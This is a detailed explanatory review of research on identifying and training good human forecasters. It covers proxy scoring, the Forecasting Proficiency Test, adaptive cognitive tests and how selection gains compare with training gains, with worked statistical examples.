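Cal is the least accurate of the three, but the crowd does much worse without him because he makes different mistakes. Dropping Ann makes the average forecast slightly more accurate, since Bob makes the same forecasts as she does. An organiser who picked the two most accurate people would choose Ann and Bob and get no benefit from averaging.

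Accurate forecasters usually improve the crowd's forecast too. *Crowd Prediction Systems* cites Budescu and Chen's work as evidence that top performers tend to do so. A forecaster's contribution is probably harder to measure than their accuracy, because one person changes the average of a panel of 20 only slightly, and it takes many resolved questions to tell a small effect from luck.

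## Recognising good forecasters early: the Hybrid Forecasting Competition

The Good Judgment Project could spend its first season finding good forecasters because it had three more seasons to use them. IARPA's follow-up tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, left much less time. From 2017, three research groups competed to find the best ways of combining human judgement with computer models. Each season lasted only six to eight months, and the organisers randomly assigned forecasters to the groups at the start. No group could win by recruiting better people, so each had to work out quickly which of its forecasters were good.

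In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) analysed two seasons of data from their own group. They wanted to know how well tests predict accuracy before forecasters have a track record, and how soon a track record becomes a better predictor.

| | 2018 season | 2019 season |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 326 unpaid volunteers | 547 paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job site |
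| Questions | 188 | 398 |
| Average questions answered | 14 | 55 |
| Activity | As much or as little as they liked | At least five forecasts in each weekly session |
| Test items beforehand | 106 (about 51 minutes) | 36 |

Of the 1,939 people who took the tests, only 559 made any forecasts, and the researchers kept the 326 who made at least five.

### What tests reveal before the first forecast

The volunteers took four reasoning tests, which covered number series, visual patterns, statistics and problems with tempting wrong answers. They also filled in questionnaires about how they think and took a quiz on world politics. Their combined score on the reasoning tests correlated with accuracy at 0.20 to 0.22, depending on how the researchers scored the forecasts. Mellers and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.22 in the earlier tournament. In the second season, two short tests of number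 skills correlated slightly more strongly with accuracy, at 0.23 to 0.30.

The other measures were less dependable. Actively open-minded thinking had a correlation of up to 0.20 with accuracy among the volunteers but almost none among the paid workers. Education helped to predict accuracy only in the first season, perhaps because just 11% of the paid workers had a degree. Scores on the politics quiz had a correlation of about 0.1 with accuracy in both seasons.

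A correlation of 0.2 is weak. If scores follow a bell curve, the forecaster with the better test result will be the more accurate of two about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

### When the record becomes the better guide

Himmelstein and colleagues sorted the first season's questions by when they resolved, and rated each volunteer after every 10 questions, up to 80. At each point, they checked how well the ratings and the tests predicted accuracy on the remaining 108 questions. They did the same in the second season at intervals of 20 questions. In both seasons, once about 20 questions had resolved, past performance predicted accuracy better than the tests did.

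But past performance included activity as well as accuracy. Until about 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts a volunteer had made predicted later accuracy better than past accuracy did. An organiser who chose people after 20 questions would therefore have chosen them largely for keenness. Among the paid workers, who were about equally active, past accuracy was the best predictor from the start.

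The 20 questions were those that had resolved in the tournament, and most people had answered only some of them. In the second season, the average person had made just nine forecasts on them, including revisions. Even a short forecasting record was therefore more useful than the tests.

The researchers scored past accuracy in three ways. The simplest was a standardised score, which overrates people who forecast late because forecasting gets easier as a deadline approaches. The second also adjusted for when each forecast was made. The third used item response theory, a technique from educational testing that gives more weight to questions that separate good forecasters from bad ones.

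To test these methods on new data, the researchers estimated volunteers' skill from the first 60 questions, used the next 64 to weight the predictors, and predicted accuracy on the last 64. For the paid workers, the three sets had 150, 150 and 98 questions. The table shows the correlations between predicted and actual accuracy.

| Prediction based on | Volunteers (202 people) | Paid workers (391 people) |
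|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Record, simple score | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Record, adjusted for timing | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Record, item response theory | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Tests and record (item response theory) | 0.39 | 0.54 |

Once a forecaster had a record of this length, adding test scores did not help predict their accuracy. Among the volunteers, though, the record was a significantly better predictor than the tests only under the most elaborate scoring method. With a correlation of 0.55 between rating and accuracy, the higher-rated of two people will be more accurate about 69% of the time.

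Track records had a smaller advantage over tests when the researchers combined everyone's forecasts and gave more weight to people with higher predicted skill. The volunteers' combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.271 without weights, 0.239 when weighted by tests, and 0.238 with the best weights based on records alone. In the second season, the unweighted crowd scored 0.339, the test-weighted crowd 0.331 and the best record-weighted crowd 0.323. For the volunteers, an hour of testing improved the combined forecasts about as much as a record over 60 questions. This slightly overstates how well tests would work on the first day, because the researchers needed resolved questions to decide how much each test should count.

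### Scoring people before the outcome is known

Waiting for even 20 questions to resolve is impractical if they take five years. Proxy scoring avoids the wait by comparing each person's forecast with the crowd's combined forecast instead of with the outcome. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, adapted the Brier score to do this. If a person gives an event a probability of p and the crowd gives it c, the person's proxy score is 2(p − c)², and lower is better.

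To see why this can work, suppose the event's true probability is q. A forecast of p has an expected Brier score of 2(p − q)² + 2q(1 − q). The second term is the same for everyone, so forecasters' expected scores differ only because of their distance from q. If the crowd is close to q, distance from the crowd ranks people in much the same order as their eventual Brier scores. The method can still work when the crowd is wrong on individual questions, provided that the crowd's errors cancel out over many questions and are unrelated to the errors of the people being scored.

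In this invented example, the crowd gives an event a 70% chance:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Proxy score | Expected Brier score if the true chance is 70% | Expected Brier score if the true chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 65% | 0.005 | 0.425 | 0.725 |
| Eli | 90% | 0.08 | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| Fay | 20% | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.32 |

If the crowd is right, proxy scores rank the three correctly as soon as they have answered. But if Fay has spotted something everyone else missed, and the true chance is 20%, she is the best forecaster but gets the worst proxy score. An organiser who selects by proxy score will tend to reject people like her. The people who remain will mostly agree with one another, so averaging their forecasts will cancel fewer errors.

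Proxy scores can also give people a reason to conform. Someone who expects the crowd to say 70% gets the best proxy score by saying 70%, whatever they believe. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, made use of this by explicitly asking forecasters to predict what others would believe and rating them on those predictions.

Proxy scores predict accuracy on questions that resolve fairly soon. Witkowski and colleagues tested them on data from a large geopolitical tournament and found them competitive with ordinary scoring when there were few questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that when two forecasters were compared after 30 questions, the one with the better proxy score was more accurate on other questions about 65% of the time.

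In the experiment by Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, people forecast 11 events five times each, at three-week intervals. Everyone answered at the same times, so nobody could gain an advantage by forecasting late. Proxy scores on five or six of the events had an average correlation of 0.44 with accuracy on the rest. Small groups chosen by such scores, and even single forecasters, came close to the accuracy of much larger crowds. The scores were slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than outstanding ones. (Atanasov and Himmelstein give the number of participants as 175 in one place and 75 in another.)

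Atanasov and Himmelstein expect proxy scores to be the most useful measure in a public tournament on existential risk, where some questions might not resolve for 100 years. But on such questions nobody can check whether the crowd is biased. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project saw their real Brier scores throughout, which probably helped to keep the crowd's forecasts realistic.

### Comparing the measures

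Atanasov and Himmelstein also compared many of these measures on the same 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters, who had all worked alone. They randomly split each person's questions in half and checked how well measures calculated from one half predicted accuracy on the other. Test and questionnaire scores didn't come from the forecasting questions, so they didn't need to be split.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy | Who was more accurate |
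|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy | 0.74 | People with better scores |
| Proxy score, all forecasts | 0.60 | People closer to the crowd |
| Proxy score, first forecasts only | 0.52 | People closer to the crowd |
| Size of updates | 0.45 | People who revised in small steps |
| Frequency of updates | 0.32 | People who revised often |
| Reasoning tests | 0.27 | People with higher scores |
| Number of questions answered | 0.25 | People who answered fewer |
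| Conscientiousness (self-rated) | 0.13 | People who rated themselves lower |
| Political knowledge | 0.10 | People with higher scores |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 | People with higher scores |
| Advanced degree | 0.01 | No difference |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 | No difference |

People's behaviour predicted their accuracy much better than what they said about themselves. Self-rated expertise was useless for predicting accuracy, even though people rated themselves very consistently across the two sets of questions. Free reasoning tests predicted accuracy as well as paid ones.

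The high figures for past accuracy and proxy scores are probably too optimistic for an organiser who selects forecasters now and relies on them next year, because accuracy is less stable between seasons than between random halves of the same period.

The researchers also used a statistical model to select the most useful combination of measures. Without accuracy data, the model gave the most weight to proxy scores for first forecasts, then to how far those forecasts were from an even split between the possible answers, and then to how people updated. Reasoning tests added very little, and political knowledge, education and open-mindedness added nothing. Proxy scores remained useful when the model also had accuracy data from half the questions. The best forecasters were therefore usually close to the crowd but willing to be confident, and they revised often in small steps.

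Item response theory was the best method among the Hybrid Forecasting Competition's volunteers, but its correlation here was only 0.22. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that simpler scores are more practical when people answer only a small share of the questions. But the volunteers also answered few of the questions, so it is unclear why the results differ.

One test from the literature review predicted forecasting accuracy better than the usual reasoning tests. It measures how consistent a person's probability judgements are with one another, and its 18-item version had a correlation of 0.50 with accuracy in the experiment with 11 events. That is a small number of events, but the test can be given to people who have no forecasting record.

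### Selecting from a few hundred people

Most organisations don't have thousands of forecasters to choose from. Katsagounos, Thomakos and colleagues (2020), in *Superforecasting reality check*, tried to find superforecasters among 314 people from one EU country, mostly from universities and the public sector. The trial lasted nine months and had 14 questions. 195 people answered at least 11 of them, which earned them free entry to a project management course worth €650.

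The researchers used the first six questions to find candidates and the last eight to confirm them. To qualify as a superforecaster, a person had to rank in the top 2% on at least five of the first six questions and at least six of the last eight. Three people passed the first stage, and two of them passed the second. Neither joined an elite team, so better teammates can't explain why they kept doing well.

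Katsagounos and colleagues treat this as evidence for superforecasters, since luck alone would almost never produce such a streak. But their rule may have rewarded boldness more than accuracy. Suppose six independent events each have a 10% chance of happening. A forecaster who always says 0% has a worse expected Brier score (0.20) than one who correctly says 10% (0.18). Yet the bold forecaster scores better on every event that doesn't happen, and 89% of the time at least five of the six don't happen.

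The results for a looser standard add to this suspicion. When the researchers replaced the top 2% with the top 25%, 38 people passed both stages. If everyone had been equally good, only about one person would have passed even the first stage. Differences in skill would raise that number, but one question is normally such a weak test of skill that a shared habit of confident forecasting seems a more likely explanation for most of the 38.

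By a rough calculation, a company that ran a six-question trial would mostly be selecting people for luck. In the Good Judgment Project, scores had a reliability of 0.88 when people had answered about 121 questions each. The Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how a test's reliability changes with its length, gives a reliability of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r) for k questions, where r is the average correlation between scores on two questions. The project's figures imply an r of about 0.057, so reliability would be about 0.27 for six questions, 0.55 for 20 and 0.71 for 40.

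The paper's figures are also inconsistent. If 195 people answered at least 11 questions each, they made at least 2,145 forecasts, but the reported total is 2,100.

The experiment also tested training. Everyone took a 40-minute course modelled on the Good Judgment Project's, and a randomly chosen half had another 20 minutes on breaking questions into parts and reasoning from similar past cases. Katsagounos and colleagues list better performance from the extra training among the paper's highlights. The group with the longer course had a somewhat better median score, but each group had one superforecaster, and the difference in how many people met the 25% standard (22 against 14) could easily be chance. Also, 109 people finished in the longer course's group and 86 in the other, so differences in who dropped out may have affected the comparison.

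## The Forecasting Proficiency Test: selection in one hour

Reasoning tests in earlier tournaments were quick, but they correlated with accuracy at only about 0.2. A forecasting record was a better guide but took months to build. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents an hour-long test meant to provide most of the benefit of a record by combining cognitive tasks with a few real forecasting questions. Most of the researchers work with the Forecasting Research Institute, and Tetlock is a co-author.

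According to a late 2025 version of the paper, the test explains 75% of the variance in accuracy between people. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.87, far higher than any test achieved in the Good Judgment Project.

### What test-takers do

Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues started with 13 cognitive tests, which together took about 103 minutes. Some are ordinary intelligence tests, such as continuing a number series. Others measure how well people handle probabilities. A test of denominator neglect, for example, might offer a choice between a lottery with 9 winning tickets in 100 and one with 1 in 10. Some people choose the first because it has more winning tickets, even though the chance of winning is lower.

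Another task measures Bayesian reasoning, which means revising a probability by the right amount when new evidence arrives. It is based on a 1966 experiment by the psychologists Phillips and Edwards. Here is an invented example. In 20 out of 100 bags, 60% of the poker chips are red and 40% are blue. In the other 80, the proportions are reversed. Someone picks a bag at random and draws three chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. All three are red. How likely is it that the bag is mostly red?

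1. Start with the base rate. The odds of picking a mostly red bag are 20 to 80, or 0.25.
2. Weigh the evidence. A red chip is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely to come from a mostly red bag, so three in a row are 1.5³ = 3.375 times as likely.
3. Multiply the two. The new odds are 0.25 × 3.375 = 0.84, which is a probability of 46%.

Someone who ignores the base rate will answer 77%, and someone who ignores the chips will answer 20%.

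The forecasting questions ask for numbers instead of yes or no. One 2024 question, given as an example in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency* by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, asked for the 12-month change in US food prices as of May. People answered with five numbers in ascending order, called quantiles. A person's 25% quantile is the number they think the true figure has a 25% chance of falling below.

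The scoring rule penalises each quantile for its distance from the outcome. In a common version, a quantile q with forecast x and outcome y has a penalty of q(y − x) if the outcome is higher than the forecast and (1 − q)(x − y) if it is lower. Suppose the five quantiles are 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%, and food prices rise by 2.1%:

| Forecaster | Five answers (%) | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up last month's figure (2.2%) and stays close to it | 1.7, 2.0, 2.2, 2.4, 2.7 | 0.20 |
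| Guesses 3% and is unsure | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.15 |
| Guesses 3% and is very sure | 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 2.02 |

The last two forecasters have the same middle estimate, but the overconfident one receives nearly twice the penalty. Looking up the latest figure reduces the penalty much more than expressing an appropriate amount of uncertainty does.

Some questions are about dollars and others about percentages, so Setti and colleagues divide each error by the standard deviation of the historical figures. They also propose an ability score that is highest when a person's answers match the pattern predicted by a statistical model for each question. They report that this score predicts accuracy on other questions well. But they fit the model to everyone's answers, so the score, like a proxy score, would penalise someone who was right to disagree with the crowd.

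The test may take only an hour, but an organiser has to wait about a month for the forecasting questions to resolve. Scoring people on how well they predict other people's forecasts avoids the wait. In *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters* (Helmer, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), participants predicted the answers of an average forecaster and of a superforecaster. Those who did this well also tended to forecast accurately themselves.

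### Does it work on new people?

The researchers first ran a pilot in which 170 people recruited on Facebook each answered 15 forecasting questions. About eight months later, they repeated the study with 1,194 people. This second study had seven waves a week apart, according to Setti and colleagues. The researchers decided in advance to use forecasts from waves 2, 4 and 6 as predictors and those from waves 1 and 7 to measure accuracy.

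In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) found that combined scores on the cognitive tests predicted forecasting accuracy about as well in a larger, new sample (a correlation of about 0.67) as in the pilot (0.71). The results were almost the same when they scored the new participants with a model fitted only to the pilot data.

A correlation of 0.67 explains about 45% of the variance in accuracy. The full test explains more because it also includes forecasting questions. An earlier version of the paper reported that the full test explained more than 60% of the variance and the cognitive tasks alone around 40%.

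In the abstract, Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues don't specify whether the 75% describes people's actual scores or an estimate corrected for measurement error. The difference can be large. Suppose that test scores and accuracy scores each have a reliability of 0.8, and that they correlate at 0.69:

- The test explains 48% of the variance in the accuracy scores people actually got.
- After correction for luck in the accuracy scores, it explains 60%.
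- After correction for errors in the test scores too, it explains 74%.

(These figures are invented, so their similarity to the published ones is not evidence for them.) An organisation should care most about the middle figure. It wants people who will be accurate in the long run, so it makes sense to remove luck from the outcome. But it has to choose people by their actual test scores, which contain errors.

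The 75% figure seems more likely to be a corrected one. For a test to explain 75% of the variance in uncorrected accuracy scores, those scores would need a reliability of at least 0.75. Based on the Good Judgment Project's data, reaching that reliability would take about 50 questions. Setti and colleagues count 32 questions in the whole study, although a question with five numerical answers probably gives more information about a person's skill than a yes-or-no question does.

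The 75% also comes from the group that designed the test, and no one else seems to have tried to reproduce it. The paper has gone through at least eight preprint versions but doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal. In June 2026, *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the test, still cited the 2024 preprint.

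### Why the correlations are so high

A correlation of 0.67 for cognitive tests is three times the 0.22 that Mellers and colleagues found for intelligence in the Good Judgment Project. One reason is probably that people recruited on Facebook differ more in ability than the project's highly educated volunteers. If test scores varied only half as much, a correlation of 0.67 would fall to about 0.41. It would fall to 0.22 only if scores varied a quarter as much, so the wider range of ability is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

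The forecasting questions also resemble the tests. They cover finance, politics, technology and energy, but all of them involve predicting the next value of a number with a known history, so people who are good at number series should do well on them. Predicting whether two countries will sign a treaty depends more on knowledge of politics.

Careless answers could also raise the correlation. Someone who rushes through a survey will do badly on both the tests and the forecasts, and a numerical forecast can be off by any amount. If so, an organisation whose applicants all take the test seriously would see a weaker correlation.

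### How superforecasters scored

Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues report that the top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as known superforecasters, and that two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile on the test. This is useful evidence because the superforecasters earned their title on a different kind of question.

But if an organisation had hired only people in the top quarter, it would have turned away a third of the superforecasters. If scores follow a bell curve and superforecasters vary about as much as other people, the average superforecaster would be at roughly the 86th percentile, which is very good but well short of the top 2%. So it is less surprising that the top fifth of test-takers could match them.

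Superforecasters may also lose some of their usual advantages on these questions, because a test that asks for one set of answers gives them little chance to consult teammates or update their forecasts. The test may therefore miss people whose main strength is diligence over several months, and it can't show that the top 20% of test-takers would do as well as superforecasters in a long tournament.

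### Choosing the next task from the answers so far

Merkle and colleagues also developed an adaptive version of the cognitive tests, which aims to save time by giving each person only the tests that are most useful for measuring someone at their level. It works like this:

1. Everyone starts with the test that is most informative about an average person.
2. The computer estimates the person's ability from all the tests taken so far.
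3. It picks the remaining test that should be most informative about someone of that ability.
4. It repeats the last two steps until no tests are left, or until the organiser decides to stop.

A test is informative about people at a certain level if small differences in their ability produce clear differences in their scores. In the model, the expected score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 1/(1 + e^−(β + αθ)), where θ is the person's ability in standard deviations from average, β is how easy the test is, and α is how strongly scores depend on ability. If β and α are both 2, someone one standard deviation below average should score 50%, an average person 88%, and someone one standard deviation above average 98%. This test separates weak people from average ones well but is much worse at separating average people from good ones.

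Information adds up across tests, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. If the tests so far have provided 4 units of information, the standard error is 0.5 standard deviations. A test that adds 5 units reduces it to 0.33. Merkle and colleagues also calculated information per minute, because an 11-minute visual pattern test may provide less information than several short tests that take the same total time.

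They first tried a fixed set of short tests on the pilot data:

| Tests | Minutes | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator neglect, problems with tempting wrong answers, numeracy, vocabulary, number series | 17 | 0.61 |
| The same, plus abstract reasoning and visual patterns | 38 | 0.67 |
| All the cognitive tests | 103 | 0.70 |

The short set gives most of the benefit in a sixth of the time. The researchers chose its tests for how much they revealed about general cognitive ability, not for their correlation with forecasting accuracy, so the result of 0.61 is probably not just due to a lucky choice of tests.

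Merkle and colleagues simulated the adaptive version, using stored answers from 146 pilot participants to work out which tests it would have given each person. It always started with the denominator neglect test, which by itself had a correlation of more than 0.5 with accuracy. After about an hour, further tests added almost nothing. Most people would have received similar tests in a similar order, so Merkle and colleagues note that an organiser could use the same order for everyone. Most of the time saved therefore seems to come from dropping slow or uninformative tests rather than from tailoring the test to each person.

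Most of the tests were better at measuring people of below-average ability than at telling good people from excellent ones. The scoring also makes exceptional people harder to recognise, because it counts any score above the pilot's highest as equal to it.

Karvetski and colleagues had a similar problem with a different method. They used a language model to look for 60 patterns of reasoning in more than 55,000 written explanations from the Good Judgment Project. People's average scores correlated with their accuracy at 0.51, but accuracy rose by 0.24 on the standardised scale across the bottom third of scores and by only 0.08 across the top third. Both methods may therefore be most useful for screening out weak forecasters before testing the rest on real questions.

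### Talent or teaching?

Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues found that sensitivity to base rates and Bayesian reasoning predicted accuracy even after they controlled for traditional measures of intelligence. Forecasting courses try to teach such skills. The Good Judgment Project's course, for example, covered base rates. An organisation that selects by test score may therefore be choosing some people who have already had this training.

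There also seems to be plenty of room for teaching. Karvetski and colleagues analysed the explanations that Good Judgment Project volunteers gave for their forecasts. They found reasoning about causes in 77% of the explanations, but statistical reasoning, which includes the use of base rates (how often similar events have happened), in only 19%.

But a skill can predict accuracy without causing it. Suppose that accuracy depends only on intelligence, with a correlation of 0.7. Suppose also that an intelligence test and a base-rate task each correlate with true intelligence at 0.8, and that the base-rate task measures no other skill. A standard regression would give both the same weight (0.34), because each picks up some of the intelligence that the other misses. The base-rate task would seem to measure a separate skill unless the analysis allowed for measurement error in the intelligence test.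 The real tests do overlap, with scores for denominator neglect and visual patterns correlating at 0.58 in the pilot. If the base-rate task predicts accuracy only because it measures intelligence, teaching people about base rates could raise their test scores without improving their forecasts.

An experiment could settle this. The organiser would give everyone the test, then randomly assign half to a lesson on base rates and Bayesian reasoning and half to an equally long lesson on an unrelated subject. Everyone would then take a second version of the test with new questions and spend several months forecasting real events.

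| Result of the lesson | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Higher test scores and better forecasts | The skills can be taught, and they help |
| Higher test scores only | People learned to do the test, or they don't apply the skills to real events |
| Better forecasts only | The lesson helped in some other way, such as by teaching people to look up more information |
| No change | The lesson didn't work |

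If only the test scores rose, this would count against both training and selection, because applicants could prepare for the test and get scores that overstated their skill. The experiment should also include questions about one-off political events, since the lesson might help only with the kind of numerical forecast used in the test.

The test would reduce the number of people the experiment needs. An organiser would normally need about 390 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an improvement of 0.2 standard deviations. If scores on the first test correlate with later accuracy at 0.67, the organiser can use them to adjust for differences that existed before the lesson, and would then need only about 220 people in each group, provided that few drop out.

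Nobody seems to have published this experiment, although part of the evidence exists. Karvetski and colleagues report that when forecasters were randomly assigned to training, their explanations used the strategies they had learned, but their accuracy did not reliably improve. This is less encouraging than the gains Chang and colleagues found. Karvetski and colleagues call for an experiment designed in advance to test the question.

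Such a study may be under way. In November 2025, Barker, Karger and colleagues invited people to predict how much different training modules would improve forecasting accuracy, as part of a study of the effects of training (*Forecasting Training Survey*, 2025). Himmelstein and Karger, who helped develop the Forecasting Proficiency Test, are both involved. No results seem to have been published yet, and the invitation doesn't mention whether participants will also take the test.

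## Training gains and selection gains on one scale

Chang and colleagues measured the benefit of training in points on the standardised Brier scale, where one point is the standard deviation of different people's scores on a single question. Selection has a benefit in the same unit, which a version of a formula from animal breeding can estimate. (Breeders use it to predict how much more milk the next generation of cows will give.)

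Expected gain = selection intensity × correlation between the two periods × spread between people

Selection intensity is the average score of the people kept, in standard deviations from the pool's mean, during the period used to choose them. Suppose ten forecasters score 1.5, 1.0, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1, −0.1, −0.4, −0.7, −1.0 and −1.5 on this scale, where higher is better. If the organiser keeps the top five, the intensity is their average, 0.74. For a large pool whose scores follow a bell curve, the intensity is φ(z)/p, where p is the share kept, z is the cut-off in standard deviations, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at the cut-off. For the top tenth, z is 1.28 and the height is 0.175, so the intensity is 0.175/0.1 = 1.75.

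Multiplying the lead by the correlation removes the part that was luck. Multiplying the result by the spread (the standard deviation of people's average scores) converts it into points.

Mellers and colleagues found a spread of 0.29 among the Good Judgment Project's forecasters, and AI Impacts cites a year-to-year correlation of 0.65 from Tetlock and Gardner's book. Keeping the top half should therefore gain 0.80 × 0.65 × 0.29 = 0.15 points. The gains in the table are calculated from the formula and are not published findings. They use the tournament's figures and two lower correlations, 0.40 for a less reliable track record and 0.22 for the reasoning tests the project gave its volunteers.

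| Share kept | Selection intensity | Gain at 0.65 | Gain at 0.40 | Gain at 0.22 (tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top three-quarters | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Top half | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Top quarter | 1.27 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Top tenth | 1.75 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Top fiftieth | 2.42 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

The project's probability training improved scores by 0.12 points in year 1, and the courses in the next three years improved them by 0.15, 0.08 and 0.07. In the training experiment, a gain of 0.10 points corresponded to a roughly 8% improvement in the ordinary Brier score. At a correlation of 0.65, a one-hour course improved scores about as much as dropping between the worst 20% and the worst 50% of the pool.

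Selection gains more than training when an organisation can keep only a small share of its candidates. Keeping the top tenth gains two to five times as much as the course did, but filling a panel of 20 then takes 200 candidates. Keeping the top fiftieth takes 1,000, and the extra 800 candidates add 0.13 points, about as much as the course added in year 1.

### How far to trust the selection figures

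The project's own data offer a rough check on the formula. With a correlation of 0.65, it predicts that the 100 best and 100 worst early forecasters in Mellers and colleagues' study should have differed by 0.61 points afterwards. The actual difference was 0.54, so the prediction was slightly high.

The formula is less reliable at the very top. On a bell curve with a spread of 0.29, the top 2% would average 0.70 points better than the mean in the year they were chosen. But the best of the 743 forecasters was only 0.57 better than the mean, while the worst was 1.32 worse. The researchers left out superforecasters, which probably explains part of this. Even so, the lopsided scores suggest that removing a few terrible forecasters improves accuracy somewhat more than the formula implies, and selecting the very best improves it somewhat less.

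The correlation of 0.65 also partly reflects people's training and teams, which explained about 12% of the differences in accuracy. If we assume that this 12% was completely stable and remove it, the gain from keeping the top half falls from 0.15 to 0.13.

Effort makes a bigger difference. In Mellers and colleagues' analysis, personal traits and working conditions together explained about 20% of the differences in accuracy. Adding how often people updated and how long they deliberated raised this to 41%. If a panel's rules made everyone work equally hard, those extra 21 percentage points would disappear as well. The top half would then gain only about 0.09 and the top tenth 0.20, as in the column for a correlation of 0.40. But an organiser willing to select people for their diligence need not make this deduction, provided they stay diligent.

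Atanasov and Himmelstein compared leaderboard ranks between seasons, and the correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 also support a figure near 0.40. In the project's prediction markets, where ranks depended on earnings, the correlations were only 0.25 and 0.18. An organisation that selects the richest traders should therefore expect them to keep only about a fifth of their lead.

At 0.40, the course improved accuracy as much as dropping somewhere between the worst third and the worst three-quarters of the pool would. An organisation with a few dozen forecasters would probably gain more from training them all than from dismissing half. One with thousands of applicants would still gain more from selection, since even the top tenth would be 0.20 better.

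AI Impacts suggests that correlations from the tournament may understate how stable scores would be on a salaried team with regular hours. The tournament's forecasters were online volunteers, and some of them presumably put in less work when they got tired or their lives changed.

The gain from selection is proportional to the spread, which is at least as uncertain as the correlation. The project's forecasters were educated volunteers. Mellers and colleagues analysed only those who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions, fewer than half of the 1,593 people who had started. Forecasters drawn from the general public would probably vary more, so selection would gain more. A team of analysts who all passed the same entrance exam might vary less. With a spread of 0.20 and a correlation of 0.65, keeping the top half would gain about 0.10.

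Selecting by track record also takes time, whereas a course can help from the first question. If a three-year programme selects the top half after its first year, the gain of 0.15 applies to only two of the three years, so it averages 0.10 over the programme. Selecting by test avoids the delay, but ordinary reasoning tests predict accuracy only weakly. Keeping the top tenth of scorers on such a test would gain about as much as sending everyone on the course. Combining intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness raises the correlation with accuracy from 0.22 to 0.31, and the gain for the top tenth from 0.11 to 0.16. Mellers and colleagues note that a combination fitted to one set of data would predict less well on new data. The Forecasting Proficiency Test would do much better than any of these if its published correlations hold up among an organisation's own applicants.

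All these gains are for individual forecasters, and averaging a panel's forecasts removes much of any gain from lower noise. Selection also leaves fewer forecasts to average, but this need not be a serious loss, since *Crowd Prediction Systems* found that small elite crowds beat larger ordinary ones.

### Why training explains so little of the variance

AI Impacts lists 15 things associated with good forecasting in the project, in rough order of importance and confidence. Past performance comes first and the one-hour course seventh, behind intelligence and domain expertise. The order at the top of the list closely follows how strongly each factor correlates with accuracy. This makes it sensible for predicting who will forecast well but misleading for deciding whether to pay for a course.

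With a correlation of 0.17, training explained only about 3% of the variance between people, yet trained people were about 0.10 points better than untrained ones. Both figures can be true because variance is an average of squared distances:

1. If half of the pool takes the course and gains 0.10 points, trained people end up 0.05 better than the overall average, and untrained people 0.05 worse.
2. The variance due to training is therefore 0.05² = 0.0025.
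3. The total variance is the square of the spread, 0.29² = 0.084.
4. Training accounts for 0.0025/0.084, or about 3%.

An organisation would gain 0.10 by dropping the worst third of its pool, if the correlation is 0.65. The share of variance that training explains also depends on how many people take the course. If only a tenth of the pool took it and gained just as much, training would explain about 1% of the variance.

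A large share of variance can likewise be a poor guide to what an organisation could gain. The number of forecasts per question explained 24% of the variance. People who made about 0.8 more forecasts per question than average (one standard deviation) were about 0.14 points more accurate, similar to the effect of a course. But ordering staff to revise their forecasts twice as often might achieve much less, if people who update often do so mostly because the question interests them.

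### Whether the two gains add up

If the course helps the best forecasters as much as it helps everyone else, an organisation can add the gains from training and selection. Taking the top tenth of an untrained pool and giving them the year 1 course would gain 0.33 + 0.12 = 0.45 points, almost the same as the 0.46 from taking the top fiftieth without training them. For a panel of 20, an hour of training could therefore let the organisation recruit from 200 candidates instead of 1,000.

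Analysts can easily count the benefit of training twice, though. If half of a pool has already taken a course that improves scores by 0.12 points, about two-thirds of the pool's top tenth will have taken it. Part of these forecasters' lead comes from the course, and retaking it will probably add little. The Good Judgment Project largely avoided this problem by choosing superforecasters from each training group separately.

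The combined gain would also be smaller if the course mostly teaches what good forecasters already do. This is plausible because the project revised its course in year 3 after watching its best forecasters. Chang and colleagues found no consistent sign that the benefit of training varied with cognitive ability. But ability was only weakly related to accuracy, so the people with the most ability in their analysis were often not the best forecasters.

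A course that helped weak forecasters more than strong ones would narrow the spread of scores. This may have happened in year 1, when the standard deviation in Chang and colleagues' figures was 0.28 among untrained people who worked alone and 0.23 and 0.24 in the two trained groups. In the next three years, the trained group's spread was at most 0.02 smaller than the untrained group's. The difference over all four years also averaged about 0.02. If all of it came from strong forecasters benefiting less, someone one standard deviation better than average would have gained about 0.02 points less than an average person. The combined gain for the top tenth would then be about 0.43 instead of 0.45.

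This is only a rough guide, because training could also narrow the spread by making everyone's forecasts less erratic, which would not reduce the benefit to strong forecasters. The figures come from ordinary participants, and the effect could differ among people as good as the superforecasters, who may have had little to learn from an hour's lesson.

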